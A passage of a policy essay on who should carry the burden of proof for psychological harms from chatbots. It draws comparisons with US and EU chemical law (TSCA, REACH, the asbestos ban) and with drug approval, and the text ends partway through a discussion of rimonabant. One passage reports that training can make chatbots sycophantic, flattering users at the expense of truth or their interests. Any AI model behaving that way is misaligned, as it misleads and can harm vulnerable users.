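# Who should bear the burden of proof for psychological harms of deployed AI

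## What a burden of proof decides

Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and many turn to them for emotional support. Others use companion chatbots, which give human-like replies and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Families and clinicians have linked both kinds to psychological harm, meaning lasting damage to a person's mental health or functioning, such as suicidality, psychosis, depression or disabling dependence. Nobody knows precisely how often chatbots cause such harm, but governments and courts still have to decide what developers may sell and when they must pay. Those decisions depend heavily on the burden of proof, which determines who has to supply the evidence and who loses while it is missing.

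Legal systems assign the burden of proof for product safety in two broad ways. One is proof before sale, which keeps a product off the market until its maker shows that it meets a safety standard. The other is proof of harm first, which lets the maker sell until a regulator or an injured person shows that the product is harmful. New medicines generally require proof before sale. Most consumer goods fall under proof of harm first, as did chatbots, because they reached the public as software.

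### Production, persuasion and standard

"Burden of proof" covers two duties that are easy to confuse. Suppose a mother sues the maker of a companion chatbot, claiming that months of conversation with it made her son suicidal. She carries the burden of production, the duty to present evidence on a question. If she presents nothing that connects the chatbot with her son's condition, the judge ends the case before a jury considers it. She presents the chat logs and a psychiatrist's opinion, so the case continues. The company's expert then points to the son's earlier depression, the two experts disagree, and the jurors cannot tell who is right. The burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the decision-maker, now settles the case, because whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how convincing the evidence must be. In an ordinary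 American civil case the standard is "more likely than not"; a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and some civil issues have a standard in between, often "clear and convincing evidence."

Now suppose the evidence is the same, but the legislature has created a rebuttable presumption that the chatbot caused the harm, meaning the court takes this as true unless the company disproves it. The jurors are as unsure as before, but the mother now wins on causation. The presumption would have changed nothing if the evidence had been overwhelming in either direction, so the allocation of the burden matters most where evidence is thin. It also affects how much evidence there is, because a company has a reason to produce evidence if it would lose without any, but is better off leaving the question unstudied if it would win by default.

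By default, American courts require the party seeking relief to prove its case. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a dispute over a school's plan for a child with a disability, the family argued that the school district should carry the burden of persuasion, partly because this would help ensure that children got the education the law promised them. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the burden stays with the party seeking relief unless there is reason to believe Congress intended otherwise.

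When one side holds the evidence, as a chatbot developer holds the logs, there is reason to require that side to produce it. A common argument is that the burden of proof should shift too, but this is weaker than it seems, because claimants routinely have to prove what a defendant did and even what the defendant was thinking. Some further reason is needed for the developer to lose when all the evidence has been produced and the answer is still unclear.

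### From lawsuits to licenses

Several arrangements fall between a lawsuit after the injury and a license before the sale. The table lists them by how much the maker must do before sale, from least to most.

| Arrangement | Who must produce evidence | Who must persuade | What happens if there is no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after injury | The injured person | The injured person must persuade a court | Sale continues and the injured person bears the loss |
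| Regulator must prove harm | The regulator | The regulator, often before a reviewing court as well | Sale continues |
| Notification with a right to object | The maker, as far as the law asks | The regulator must find grounds before a deadline | Sale begins when the deadline passes |
| Maker's own documented assessment | The maker, for its own files | Nobody before sale; a regulator may ask for the file later | Sale breaks the law, though possibly nobody notices |
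| Outside audit | The maker | The maker must persuade the auditor | No certificate, and no sale if the law requires one |
| Approval before sale | The maker | The maker must persuade the regulator | No sale |

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) describes the arrangement in the bottom row, where the applicant carries both burdens. The applicant must research the risks and hand over the results, then convince the agency that the product meets the standard in the statute. American law treats new drugs and pesticides this way. Small procedural details can move a product up or down the table. Sachs notes that before 1962, an application to sell a new drug in the United States counted as approved unless the government issued an order to the contrary, which made it a notification with a right to object. After 1962, a new drug could not be sold until the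 government approved it.

Real regimes also combine rows. A maker may need a license and still face lawsuits, or may write its own assessment under a regulator that can later order the product off the market.

### When to hold a product back

A decision-maker who does not know whether a product is harmful can make two errors. A false approval allows a harmful product to be sold. A false refusal withholds, restricts or scares people away from a product that would have done more good than harm. Let *p* be the probability that the product is harmful, *H* the net loss if a harmful product is sold, and *B* the net benefit lost if a safe one is withheld.

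Selling the product carries an expected loss of *p* × *H*. Holding it back carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Holding back is the better choice when the first figure is larger than the second:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *B*, and so

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad (*H* = *B*), the threshold is 50%, and the product should stay off the market only if it is more likely harmful than not. If a false approval is nine times as bad (*H* = 9*B*), the threshold falls to 10%. A chatbot with a 20% chance of being harmful would go on sale under the first assumption but stay off the market under the second.

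The rule also shows how the standard of proof and the burden of persuasion work together. A threshold of 10% in effect requires the maker to prove safety with 90% confidence. If the regulator must instead prove harm with 90% confidence, the product stays on sale until the probability of harm passes 90%. Under a "more likely than not" standard, both allocations put the threshold at 50%, so strictly speaking the choice between them matters only in a tie. In practice it matters more, because an agency with no studies to review finds that neither side has proved its case and applies the default, rather than estimating a probability of, say, 30%.

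Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, reaches a related conclusion about court cases. Requiring less evidence deters more harmful conduct but also discourages more useful conduct, and the best evidence requirement depends on that tradeoff. The factors that determine it have almost nothing to do with those behind the "more likely than not" standard.

The formula leaves out a good deal, including the cost of evidence. A perfect test would spare society the expected loss from the better of the two uninformed choices, which is the smaller of *pH* and (1 − *p*)*B*. If *H* = 9*B* and *p* is 10%, that loss is 0.9*B*, so even an expensive test may be worth running. If *p* is 1%, the loss is only 0.09*B*. The formula also does not cover who should do the testing. Whoever already has the data and can change the product can usually investigate at the lowest cost, and for a chatbot that is the developer.

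Some evidence of harm is likely to emerge only after a product goes on sale. Detecting rare harms takes more users than any prelaunch trial is likely to have, and detecting slow harms takes more time. Refusing approval therefore cuts off one source of evidence that might have justified it. But selling the product provides that evidence only if someone does postmarket monitoring (collecting evidence on a product's effects after it is on sale), which the maker may prefer not to do. A limited launch with compulsory monitoring is an option between full approval and refusal.

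### Liability or regulation

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the classic account of when to wait for injuries and rely on liability, and when to regulate beforehand. Shavell argues that the choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would ever face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. On this account, activities with serious hazards to health or the environment tend to call for direct regulation, while the typical accident can be left mainly to the courts.

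*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that liability works well when victims naturally see how the harm came about, and less well when finding out takes government effort. It also explains that a firm has too little reason to prevent harm it could not pay for. Lawsuits have the advantage of incurring costs only when harm occurs, but by several estimates their administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

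Chatbots meet some criteria on this list better than others. The developer knows far more about its model than an agency does, which is a reason to let the developer choose the precautions and make it pay for mistakes. The largest developers could pay for many injuries, but a small firm selling a companion app might not be able to pay for even one. The main weakness of this approach is that developers may escape suit, since a person who becomes dependent on a chatbot may never think of it as the cause, and a family may never see the conversations. Shavell shows that if an injurer pays for only a fraction *q* of the harm it does, damages have to rise to 1/*q* times the harm to keep its incentives right. If one injury in twenty ended in a judgment, each successful claimant would have to receive twenty times the loss, which few courts seem likely to award.

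What the claimant has to prove matters as well. Under negligence, the usual rule, the injured person must show that the maker took less care than it should have. Under strict liability, the maker pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell points out that under negligence, a firm that takes due care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to limit how widely its product spreads. This gap seems important for a product with a mass audience.

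*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) presents a formal model in which using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability falls short because some injurers are never sued or cannot pay.

### The dispute over precaution

People who want developers to prove safety first often appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that regulators should not wait for certainty before acting on a threat. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument against it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he accepts weak versions, under which a lack of decisive evidence does not justify inaction, but objects to a strong version that calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, even if the evidence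 is speculative and the cost is high.

Sunstein objects that this version gives no guidance. Regulation carries risks too, so a principle that forbids risky steps also forbids regulation. Long testing keeps good drugs from patients as well as dangerous ones. Some antidepressants may slightly raise the risk of breast cancer, but leaving depression untreated is also dangerous. After the Chernobyl disaster the Soviet Union relocated 400,000 people, and Sunstein cites a radiation researcher's complaint that nobody had weighed the anxiety, depression and suicides that relocation could cause against the radiation harm it may have prevented. He argues that the principle seems usable only because people consider some of the effects and overlook others. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, and they feel losses more than missed gains. Chatbots fit that description well, because a suicide after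 months of conversation makes the news and a chatbot helping someone through a bad night does not.

Sachs replies that few people hold the version Sunstein criticizes. In his own version, regulation should apply by default when a product poses *serious* threats to health or the environment, even if the science is incomplete, and the product's proponent bears the burden of overcoming that presumption. The proponent does not have to prove zero risk. The legislature decides what the proponent must show, which could be that benefits exceed costs, and the restriction in the meantime could be a warning or a limit on use instead of a ban. Sachs's best illustration is the medical license. Requiring one reduces the number of doctors, which can lead to deaths where doctors are scarce, yet all fifty American states require it without any sign of paralysis.

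Sachs also argues that the burden of proof affects a firm's incentive to study safety. A firm that must prove its product safe will pay for research. If the government must prove harm instead, the firm may do better not to investigate, since whatever it finds could be used against it. Sachs thinks American chemicals law discouraged research in this way.

Sachs seems right that some default has to apply while the evidence is missing, and that the default affects how much evidence there will be. The medical license shows that legislators can choose a default when there are risks on both sides, but not that they chose well. To choose well, they still need some estimate of *H* and *B*, which is close to what Sunstein was asking for. Sachs also concedes more than his title suggests. He would reserve prior approval for serious threats that milder tools cannot handle, and he leaves chainsaws and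 skydiving to the liability system, partly because people accept some risks knowingly. That reason only partly applies to chatbots. Adults choose to talk to them, but they can hardly consent to a risk that nobody has measured, and the consent of a child or of someone losing touch with reality counts for less.

The two positions are closest on what to do when evidence is weak. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence supports more research, stronger evidence supports public disclosure, and still stronger evidence supports controls. Both positions are compatible with a duty on developers to investigate.

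### Why psychological harm is hard to prove

Depression, suicidal thoughts and psychosis are all common among people who have never used a chatbot, so someone harmed by a chatbot can be unable to prove it. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 5,000 would have a severe mental health crisis in a given year anyway, and it causes 500 more. The chatbot then caused about 9% of the 5,500 crises. Without further evidence about the individual, none of the 5,500 people can show that the chatbot was more likely than not the cause, so the developer pays nothing for the 500 real injuries. The chatbot would have to more than double the number of crises before statistics alone could show that it probably caused a particular claimant's crisis. Shavell discusses the same difficulty with a factory whose pollution adds to cancers that also have other causes. He points out that making the factory pay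 for every cancer in the area is no solution, because that could close down a business worth having. Chat logs may give a particular claimant evidence that a tumor can't, but a record of what the chatbot wrote cannot establish what would have happened without it.

Comparing users with non-users does not establish whether a companion chatbot causes harm, because people may seek one out when they are already lonely or depressed. Its users would then be worse off on average even if it had no effect on them. Randomly assigning people to use the product or not avoids this problem. But a short trial will miss dependence that takes a year to develop, and an average over all participants can hide severe damage to a few of them.

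The same product may also help people. Suppose the chatbot in the example prevents 800 crises a year while causing the 500. The yearly total falls from 5,000 to 4,700, so a study that counts only totals would correctly show a benefit to the population as a whole, and a regulator applying the threshold rule might well let the product stay on sale. But the 500 people it injured would each still have a reasonable claim to compensation.

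Chatbots add another difficulty because the product keeps changing. A developer first trains a model on a large body of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, which push it toward replies that the raters prefer. This further training can teach sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. Before release, the developer usually tests the model, writes standing instructions that precede every conversation, and adds filters for dangerous content. The finished system typically runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can retrain the model, rewrite the instructions, loosen a filter or add a memory of past conversations, and every user gets the new version under the old name. Such changes may come every few weeks. A year-long study can therefore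 end with a finding about a chatbot that no longer exists, and a claimant may have to establish which version was running on a particular night. The same control lets the developer give two versions to randomly chosen groups of users, compare what happens to the users, and withdraw the worse version the same day, which few manufacturers have ever been able to do.

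## Industrial chemicals in the United States and the European Union

Companies sell largely the same solvents, flame retardants and plastic additives in the United States and the European Union, but the two places divide the burden of proof differently. For its first forty years, the American law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), mostly required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prove harm before restricting a chemical. The European law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), took effect in 2007 and requires companies to provide safety data before they can sell a chemical. Medicines and pesticides fall under separate laws in both places.

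### Ordering a test under the 1976 law

Before making a new chemical, a company had to notify EPA and submit any safety data it already had, but it did not have to produce more. According to *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a comparison of the two laws by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, only about 15% of the notices included health and safety data, so EPA staff often had to estimate a chemical's hazards from those of molecules with a similar structure. If they did not act within 90 days, production could begin.

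Chemicals already on the market faced even less scrutiny. There were about 62,000 of them when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and their makers did not have to test anything unless EPA issued a rule for the chemical in question. Issuing one took several steps:

1. EPA had to find that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. Alternatively, it could find that companies made the chemical in substantial quantities and that people or the environment had substantial exposure to it.
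2. EPA had to find that the existing data were too thin to predict the chemical's effects.
3. EPA had to find that testing was necessary to fill the gap.
4. EPA then had to publish a proposed rule, consider comments from the public and issue a final rule.

The first step was often circular because EPA needed evidence of a possible risk before it could order the tests most likely to reveal one. The alternative ground avoided this problem for chemicals in very wide use, but EPA still had to make its case one chemical at a time. Agency officials told GAO that finishing a rule could take two to ten years. By 2007, EPA had ordered tests for about 200 existing chemicals, roughly one for every 300 on the market in 1979, and had negotiated testing agreements for about 60 more.

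EPA could also demand studies that companies already had, and it received nearly 50,000 of them under rules covering about 1,000 chemicals. Any company that came across evidence of a substantial risk had to report it. But a company that ran no tests had nothing to report, which is why Sachs thinks the law discouraged research.

EPA had more success getting companies to volunteer basic data than detailed follow-up data. It invited them to provide basic data on about 2,800 chemicals produced in high volumes, and companies sponsored all but about 300. In a pilot program on children's exposure, EPA had decided by 2007 that five chemicals needed further study. The sponsor of one agreed to supply the data, the sponsor of two others declined because it had stopped making them, and the sponsor of the remaining two had not decided.

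### The asbestos ban

Restricting an existing chemical was harder still. EPA had to show that the chemical presented or would present an unreasonable risk, taking into account its benefits and the economic cost of regulation. EPA then had to choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection. From 1976 until Congress rewrote the law in 2016, EPA used this power to restrict five chemicals or classes of chemicals: PCBs, certain chlorofluorocarbons, dioxin, hexavalent chromium and asbestos.

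The asbestos rule shows why there were so few. Asbestos causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, and the evidence against it was about as strong as for any chemical. EPA began work in 1979, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 ordered a ban on almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and cost $450 million to $800 million.

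Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the rule back to EPA. The formal standard of proof was modest. EPA needed "substantial evidence," which the court defined as less than the weight of the evidence, and the court presumed the rule valid until a challenger showed otherwise. EPA lost mainly because of how much it had to prove. The court read "least burdensome" as ranking the regulatory options, with warning labels near the bottom and a total ban at the top. To justify a ban, EPA had to work out the costs and benefits of the less burdensome options and show that none of them would be enough. But EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation under TSCA and one with no asbestos manufacture.

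Some of the court's other criticisms would have been fair whichever side had the burden of proof. EPA counted lives saved only up to the year 2000, then cited the later lives it hadn't counted to justify the most expensive parts of the ban. By its own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. EPA had also declined to assess the harm from substitutes, even those known to cause cancer, which is the kind of neglected risk Sunstein warns about. But requiring an agency to quantify every intermediate option gives opponents many grounds for challenge, and EPA had already spent ten years on this one substance.

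EPA then largely stopped using the power. Rothschild (2024) writes that the law was long considered a dead letter after the asbestos decision. The surviving part of the ban mainly covered products nobody was selling. According to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*, the 1989 rule still prohibited new uses of asbestos, but most existing products stayed on the market.

EPA did much better with new chemicals. GAO found that EPA's full review of 33,000 new chemicals led to some action to reduce risk for more than 3,800, or about 12%. Companies withdrew their notices in over 1,700 of these cases, sometimes after learning that EPA planned controls, and EPA ordered workplace protections or testing in over 1,300. EPA could act on a new chemical if it lacked enough information and the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. An agency director told GAO that this was easier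 to show than that a chemical "will present" one. No factory or customer depended on the product yet, which presumably made companies more willing to accept controls or withdraw.

### No data, no market

Under REACH, by contrast, a company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a chemical a year may not sell it in the EU without registering it with the European Chemicals Agency. The regulation's term for this principle is "no data, no market." It applies to old chemicals as well as new ones, though companies had up to 11 years to register the old ones.

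The amount of data depends on the volume. The table gives GAO's count of the tests that each tonnage band could require.

| Yearly volume per company | Physical and chemical properties | Human health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne or more | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 tonnes or more | 17 | 12 | 7 |
| 100 tonnes or more | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | 17 | 16 | 21 |

These are upper estimates, because a company may rely on existing studies or computer models, and not every test applies to every chemical. The equivalent figure for an existing chemical under TSCA was zero. Volume is an imperfect guide to danger, but it is easy to measure and roughly tracks exposure. Basing the requirements on volume also lets regulators ask for data without first suspecting a chemical.

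To register a chemical, the company assesses it and submits a file. The agency checks that the file is complete but examines the content of only some files, usually after sales have begun, so a registered chemical has not necessarily been approved. Registration gives the maker the burden of production but does not require it to persuade anyone that the chemical is safe.

Authorisation puts the burden of proof on the applicant for a small group of the most dangerous chemicals. The agency first places a chemical on a candidate list, for example because it causes cancer or builds up in living things. The European Commission then decides which of the listed chemicals need authorisation, and after a set date nobody may use those chemicals without it. An applicant must show that it can adequately control the risk. If it cannot, it must show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk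 and that no suitable alternative exists. An application should fail if the evidence is inconclusive.

This shifts the burden of persuasion only for chemicals on the authorisation list. Regulators must identify the hazard and list the chemical before anyone has to apply for authorisation, and the list has only about 60 entries. For all other chemicals, authorities that want a restriction must show that the risk is unacceptable.

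### What REACH has delivered

Critics of REACH say that it acts slowly and produces paperwork, and it does produce a lot of paperwork. Companies had registered more than 21,000 substances by the last registration deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018. That is a hundred times as many as EPA had ordered tests for by 2007, though a registration may contain little new testing.

Incomplete files are a serious weakness. The European Chemicals Agency has found safety information missing from most of the files it has examined in depth. It chose many of those files because something already looked wrong, so the share of incomplete files among all registrations is probably lower. A company with a deficient file can usually keep selling while the agency asks for more information. The "no data, no market" rule therefore depends on how well files are checked, and a company that expects no check may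 save money by submitting a thin file.

The EU has adopted restrictions faster than the United States did under its old law, but the process is still slow. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports 11 restrictions adopted since 2022, with six more in the final stages of evaluation. EPA adopted five in its first three decades under TSCA. The comparison is rough, since one restriction can cover a single use of one substance or a whole class of chemicals. The largest current proposal concerns PFAS, the very persistent "forever chemicals" found in products such as nonstick pans and firefighting foam. Five European countries submitted it in January 2023. The Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the EU's environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, would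 say only that the restriction could still come by the end of the year.

The critics are therefore right about the delay, but it comes mostly from the part of REACH that resembles the old American system, in which officials have to prove their case before they can restrict a chemical. Registration data can make that easier, but officials still have to prove the case, and the data do not settle what happens when the evidence is ambiguous.

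It is harder to say whether the benefits justify the cost. Before REACH became law, the European Commission forecast that testing and registration would cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion over 11 years, and suggested that the health benefits might be around €50 billion over 30 years. The Commission calculated the cost by adding up tests and fees, but it based the benefit on assumptions about how much disease chemicals cause and how much of it REACH would prevent, so the benefit figure is not evidence that the law works. EPA officials likewise told GAO that the costs of regulating a chemical are usually easier to document than its risks. Measuring the actual health effect would require detecting small changes in diseases that have many causes and can take decades to appear.

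### The American overhaul of 2016

Congress amended TSCA in 2016, partly because of the asbestos decision, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*. The amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement and allowed EPA to require tests by order, without a full rulemaking. EPA must also now make a finding on each new chemical before production can start; previously, production could start if EPA did not act. Congress had made a similar change for new drugs in 1962.

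A company may go ahead with a new chemical if EPA finds that it is "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk. If EPA finds that the chemical "may present" such a risk, or that it has too little information to judge, the agency must impose restrictions. Uncertainty therefore works largely against the company, although EPA makes the finding.

Chemical companies say this has gone badly. Richard Engler, a former EPA chemist who now works for a firm advising chemical companies, told a Senate committee that reviews regularly run past their legal deadlines and that one client went into liquidation while waiting (*Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, 2026). EPA usually received at least 600 full notices of new chemicals a year before 2016, but received 437 in fiscal year 2017 and 156 in fiscal year 2025. Notices that a company had begun production or import fell from 364 in 2015 to 42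 in 2025.

Engler's main complaint is that EPA finds that a chemical "may present" a risk whenever it has any hazard above the lowest category, even if the agency's own worst-case assumptions show no risk. One client had developed a biodegradable laundry ingredient that was less toxic to fish than others of its kind. Engler says one site would have had to handle seven times the ingredient's annual production to exceed EPA's level of concern, but EPA restricted the ingredient anyway because somebody might exceed that level in the future.

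If this account is right, it complicates Sachs's argument that companies will pay for research when they have to prove safety, because they will do so only if good results can satisfy the regulator. Engler says that companies now avoid testing because, unless it shows that the hazard is low, it neither shortens the review nor prevents a restriction. When almost no product can meet the standard, a duty to prove safety can discourage companies from producing data, much as the old law did.

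Engler was speaking for an industry coalition, and the falling numbers do not measure how many useful chemicals the country has lost. EPA's fee for a standard notice also rose from $2,500 to $37,000, which would discourage some applications under any burden of proof. Some of the chemicals that never reached the market may have been harmful. Democrats at the same hearing pointed to a shortage of EPA staff, as Bloomberg Law's *Republicans Deride 'Burdensome' EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews* (2026) reported. Engler replies that the number of decisions barely changed after EPA's budget rose in 2023. The fall is still too large to dismiss, and it probably includes many false refusals. Engler also says some companies have given up on American approval and launched their chemicals elsewhere, including in the EU under REACH, which suggests that a strict European-style law need not drive innovation away.

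### Why older products have an advantage

The restrictions put new chemicals at a disadvantage partly because older competing chemicals are not subject to them. Engler explains that customers who buy a restricted chemical must keep records, with fines of nearly $50,000 a day for missing ones, so they prefer unrestricted products already on the market. The older product may be more toxic, in which case a strict rule that applies only to new chemicals can keep people exposed to the greater hazard. The company selling the older product also has little reason to want the rule changed.

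European law made the same distinction before REACH. It exempted about 100,000 substances already on the market by 1981 from the tests it required for new ones. REACH removed most of this difference in data requirements, but it gave companies years to comply for existing chemicals.

Regulators have practical reasons to treat existing products more gently, since factories and customers depend on them and a regulator cannot review tens of thousands at once. Long use is evidence of safety only if someone has been measuring the harm, although people tend to trust a product that has been around for years. A law that required proof of safety only for new chatbots would have the same problem. The chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use would stay on sale without that proof, and the law would protect their makers from newer and possibly safer competitors.

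Congress tried to reduce the advantage in 2016 with amendments requiring EPA to review existing chemicals and restrict those with unreasonable risks. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) described a case about the solvent methylene chloride as the first court test of a rule under this mandate. EPA's 2024 rule prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and put strict controls on the rest, according to Jones's *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (2026).

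On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, an analysis from the firm where Engler works, explains that the court found EPA's risk assessment unsupported by substantial evidence and inconsistent with the best available science. EPA still bore the burden of persuasion after the "least burdensome" requirement was removed, and the same court again found its proof inadequate.

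EPA issued a new ban in 2024, this time on several uses of chrysotile asbestos. The Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to it in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (November 19, 2026) because no challenger had standing to sue. The ban therefore remains in force, 47 years after EPA began work on the first one, but the court did not rule on whether EPA had proved its case.

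### Reform in late 2026

By early December 2026, attempts to rewrite both laws had stalled. In January, Republicans on a House committee released a draft that would speed up approval of new chemicals and narrow the concerns EPA could raise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). A Senate committee published its own draft in February. In August, SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) noted that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates had urged the Senate not to weaken the law.

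Congress postponed the amendments as the November elections approached and extended only EPA's power to charge fees, until December 11. Democrats then won both chambers. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, wrote that the outgoing Congress might renew the fees but probably would not change the substance of the law.

The European Commission promised a broad revision of REACH in 2020. Its internal review board rejected a draft in September 2025, and on April 27, 2026, Roswall announced that there would be no proposal (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). Industry groups welcomed the decision and environmental groups opposed it. The decision appears to end a plan to make companies register polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, which REACH has so far exempted. Lorusso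 (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, points out that the Commission can still amend the technical annexes without a new law, but it has not made clear which changes it will pursue.

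## Medicines with psychiatric side effects

The EU and the United States both require proof before sale for every new medicine, a stricter rule than most chemicals face. Doctors and regulators have suspected several medicines of causing depression or suicidal behavior, so they have long experience with the kinds of harm that people now attribute to chatbots.

### What a maker must show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the safety of new drugs since 1938. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The amendments ended approval by default and required makers to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works.

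A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then seeks the FDA's permission to test it in people. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen volunteers, usually healthy, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they randomly assign several hundred to a few thousand patients to receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, which may be a placebo or an existing treatment. The company submits the results, and the FDA approves the drug only if the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency assesses many new drugs in much the same way, and the European Commission makes the final decision.

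Drug trials can miss rare side effects. Most trials supporting FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. If none of 1,000 patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 cases among a million users. Psychiatric reactions are even harder to detect because some patients on placebo also become depressed or suicidal.

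Once a drug is on sale, the FDA can act on weaker evidence than it demands from an applicant. Its labeling rules call for a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal link, even if nobody has established causation. The most prominent kind is the boxed warning. Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order new safety trials after a drug reaches the market, which places the burden of production on the maker while sales continue.

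### What the 1962 law cost

The best-known estimate comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). About 40 new drugs a year reached the American market in the decade before the amendments, and about 16 a year in the years afterward. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared under the old law, and attributed the shortfall to the amendments. He then looked for an offsetting benefit, reasoning that if the old system had let through many useless drugs, doctors should have learned to stop prescribing them. He saw little sign of this and concluded that the amendments cost consumers the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion a year they spent on drugs.

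Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and also fell abroad. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, so the American law probably explains only part of the decline. Peltzman's measure of benefit is also doubtful, because it assumes that doctors can tell from experience which drugs work. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products that had reached the market before makers had to prove effectiveness, it found over 1,000 ineffective.

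Some of the delay was avoidable. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that turned out to be unsafe. The companies still had to prove the same things. A regulator can therefore reduce the harm from delay by reviewing drugs faster, without moving the burden of proof.

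### Safety problems after approval

Regulators discover many drug risks only after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later prompted an FDA safety communication, received a boxed warning or were withdrawn over safety concerns. The first such event typically occurred about four years after approval.

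Psychiatric drugs had nearly four times the rate of events of other drugs, after adjustment for other characteristics. Fricker, covering the study for the medical news site ecancer, reports figures of 60% for psychiatric treatments and 21.4% for cancer and blood treatments, the lowest group. Part of the gap may reflect FDA warnings that apply to a whole class of drugs, since each one counts as an event for every drug in the class.

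Rushed decisions may be a problem too. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times the event rate of others. Those with accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on early indicators of benefit, had 2.2 times the rate. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had about half the rate, perhaps because the FDA reviews the easiest cases fastest.

In a more recent study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found that 23.2% of 560 drugs approved through 2019 had later safety actions. These actions came sooner for drugs in two of the FDA's programs for speeding up important treatments, but also for drugs whose review took more than 400 days. Long reviews may indicate that the reviewers already had doubts.

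Only three of Downing's 222 drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, and most of the rest presumably still did more good than harm, so these figures don't measure how many drugs were wrongly approved. Not every warning was correct, either. The 222 drugs probably include varenicline, a stop-smoking drug whose boxed warning the FDA later removed.

### Rimonabant in Europe and the United States

Rimonabant reduces appetite by blocking a brain receptor that also responds to cannabis. The EU authorized it in June 2006 for people who were obese, or overweight with other risk factors. Its French maker, Sanofi-Aventis, sold it there as Acomplia, with a warning about depression from the start.

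The company's application to the FDA rested mainly on four trials. According to MDedge's *Maker of Weight-Loss Drug Pulls Application*, patients taking the drug lost about 5% of their weight on average, and the FDA estimated that they were 1.9 times as likely as those on placebo to have a psychiatric adverse event. Pink Sheet's *Rimonabant linked to depression, anxiety* reported that an independent analysis of the same trials found that patients on the drug were 2.5 times as likely as those on placebo to stop treatment because of depressed mood.

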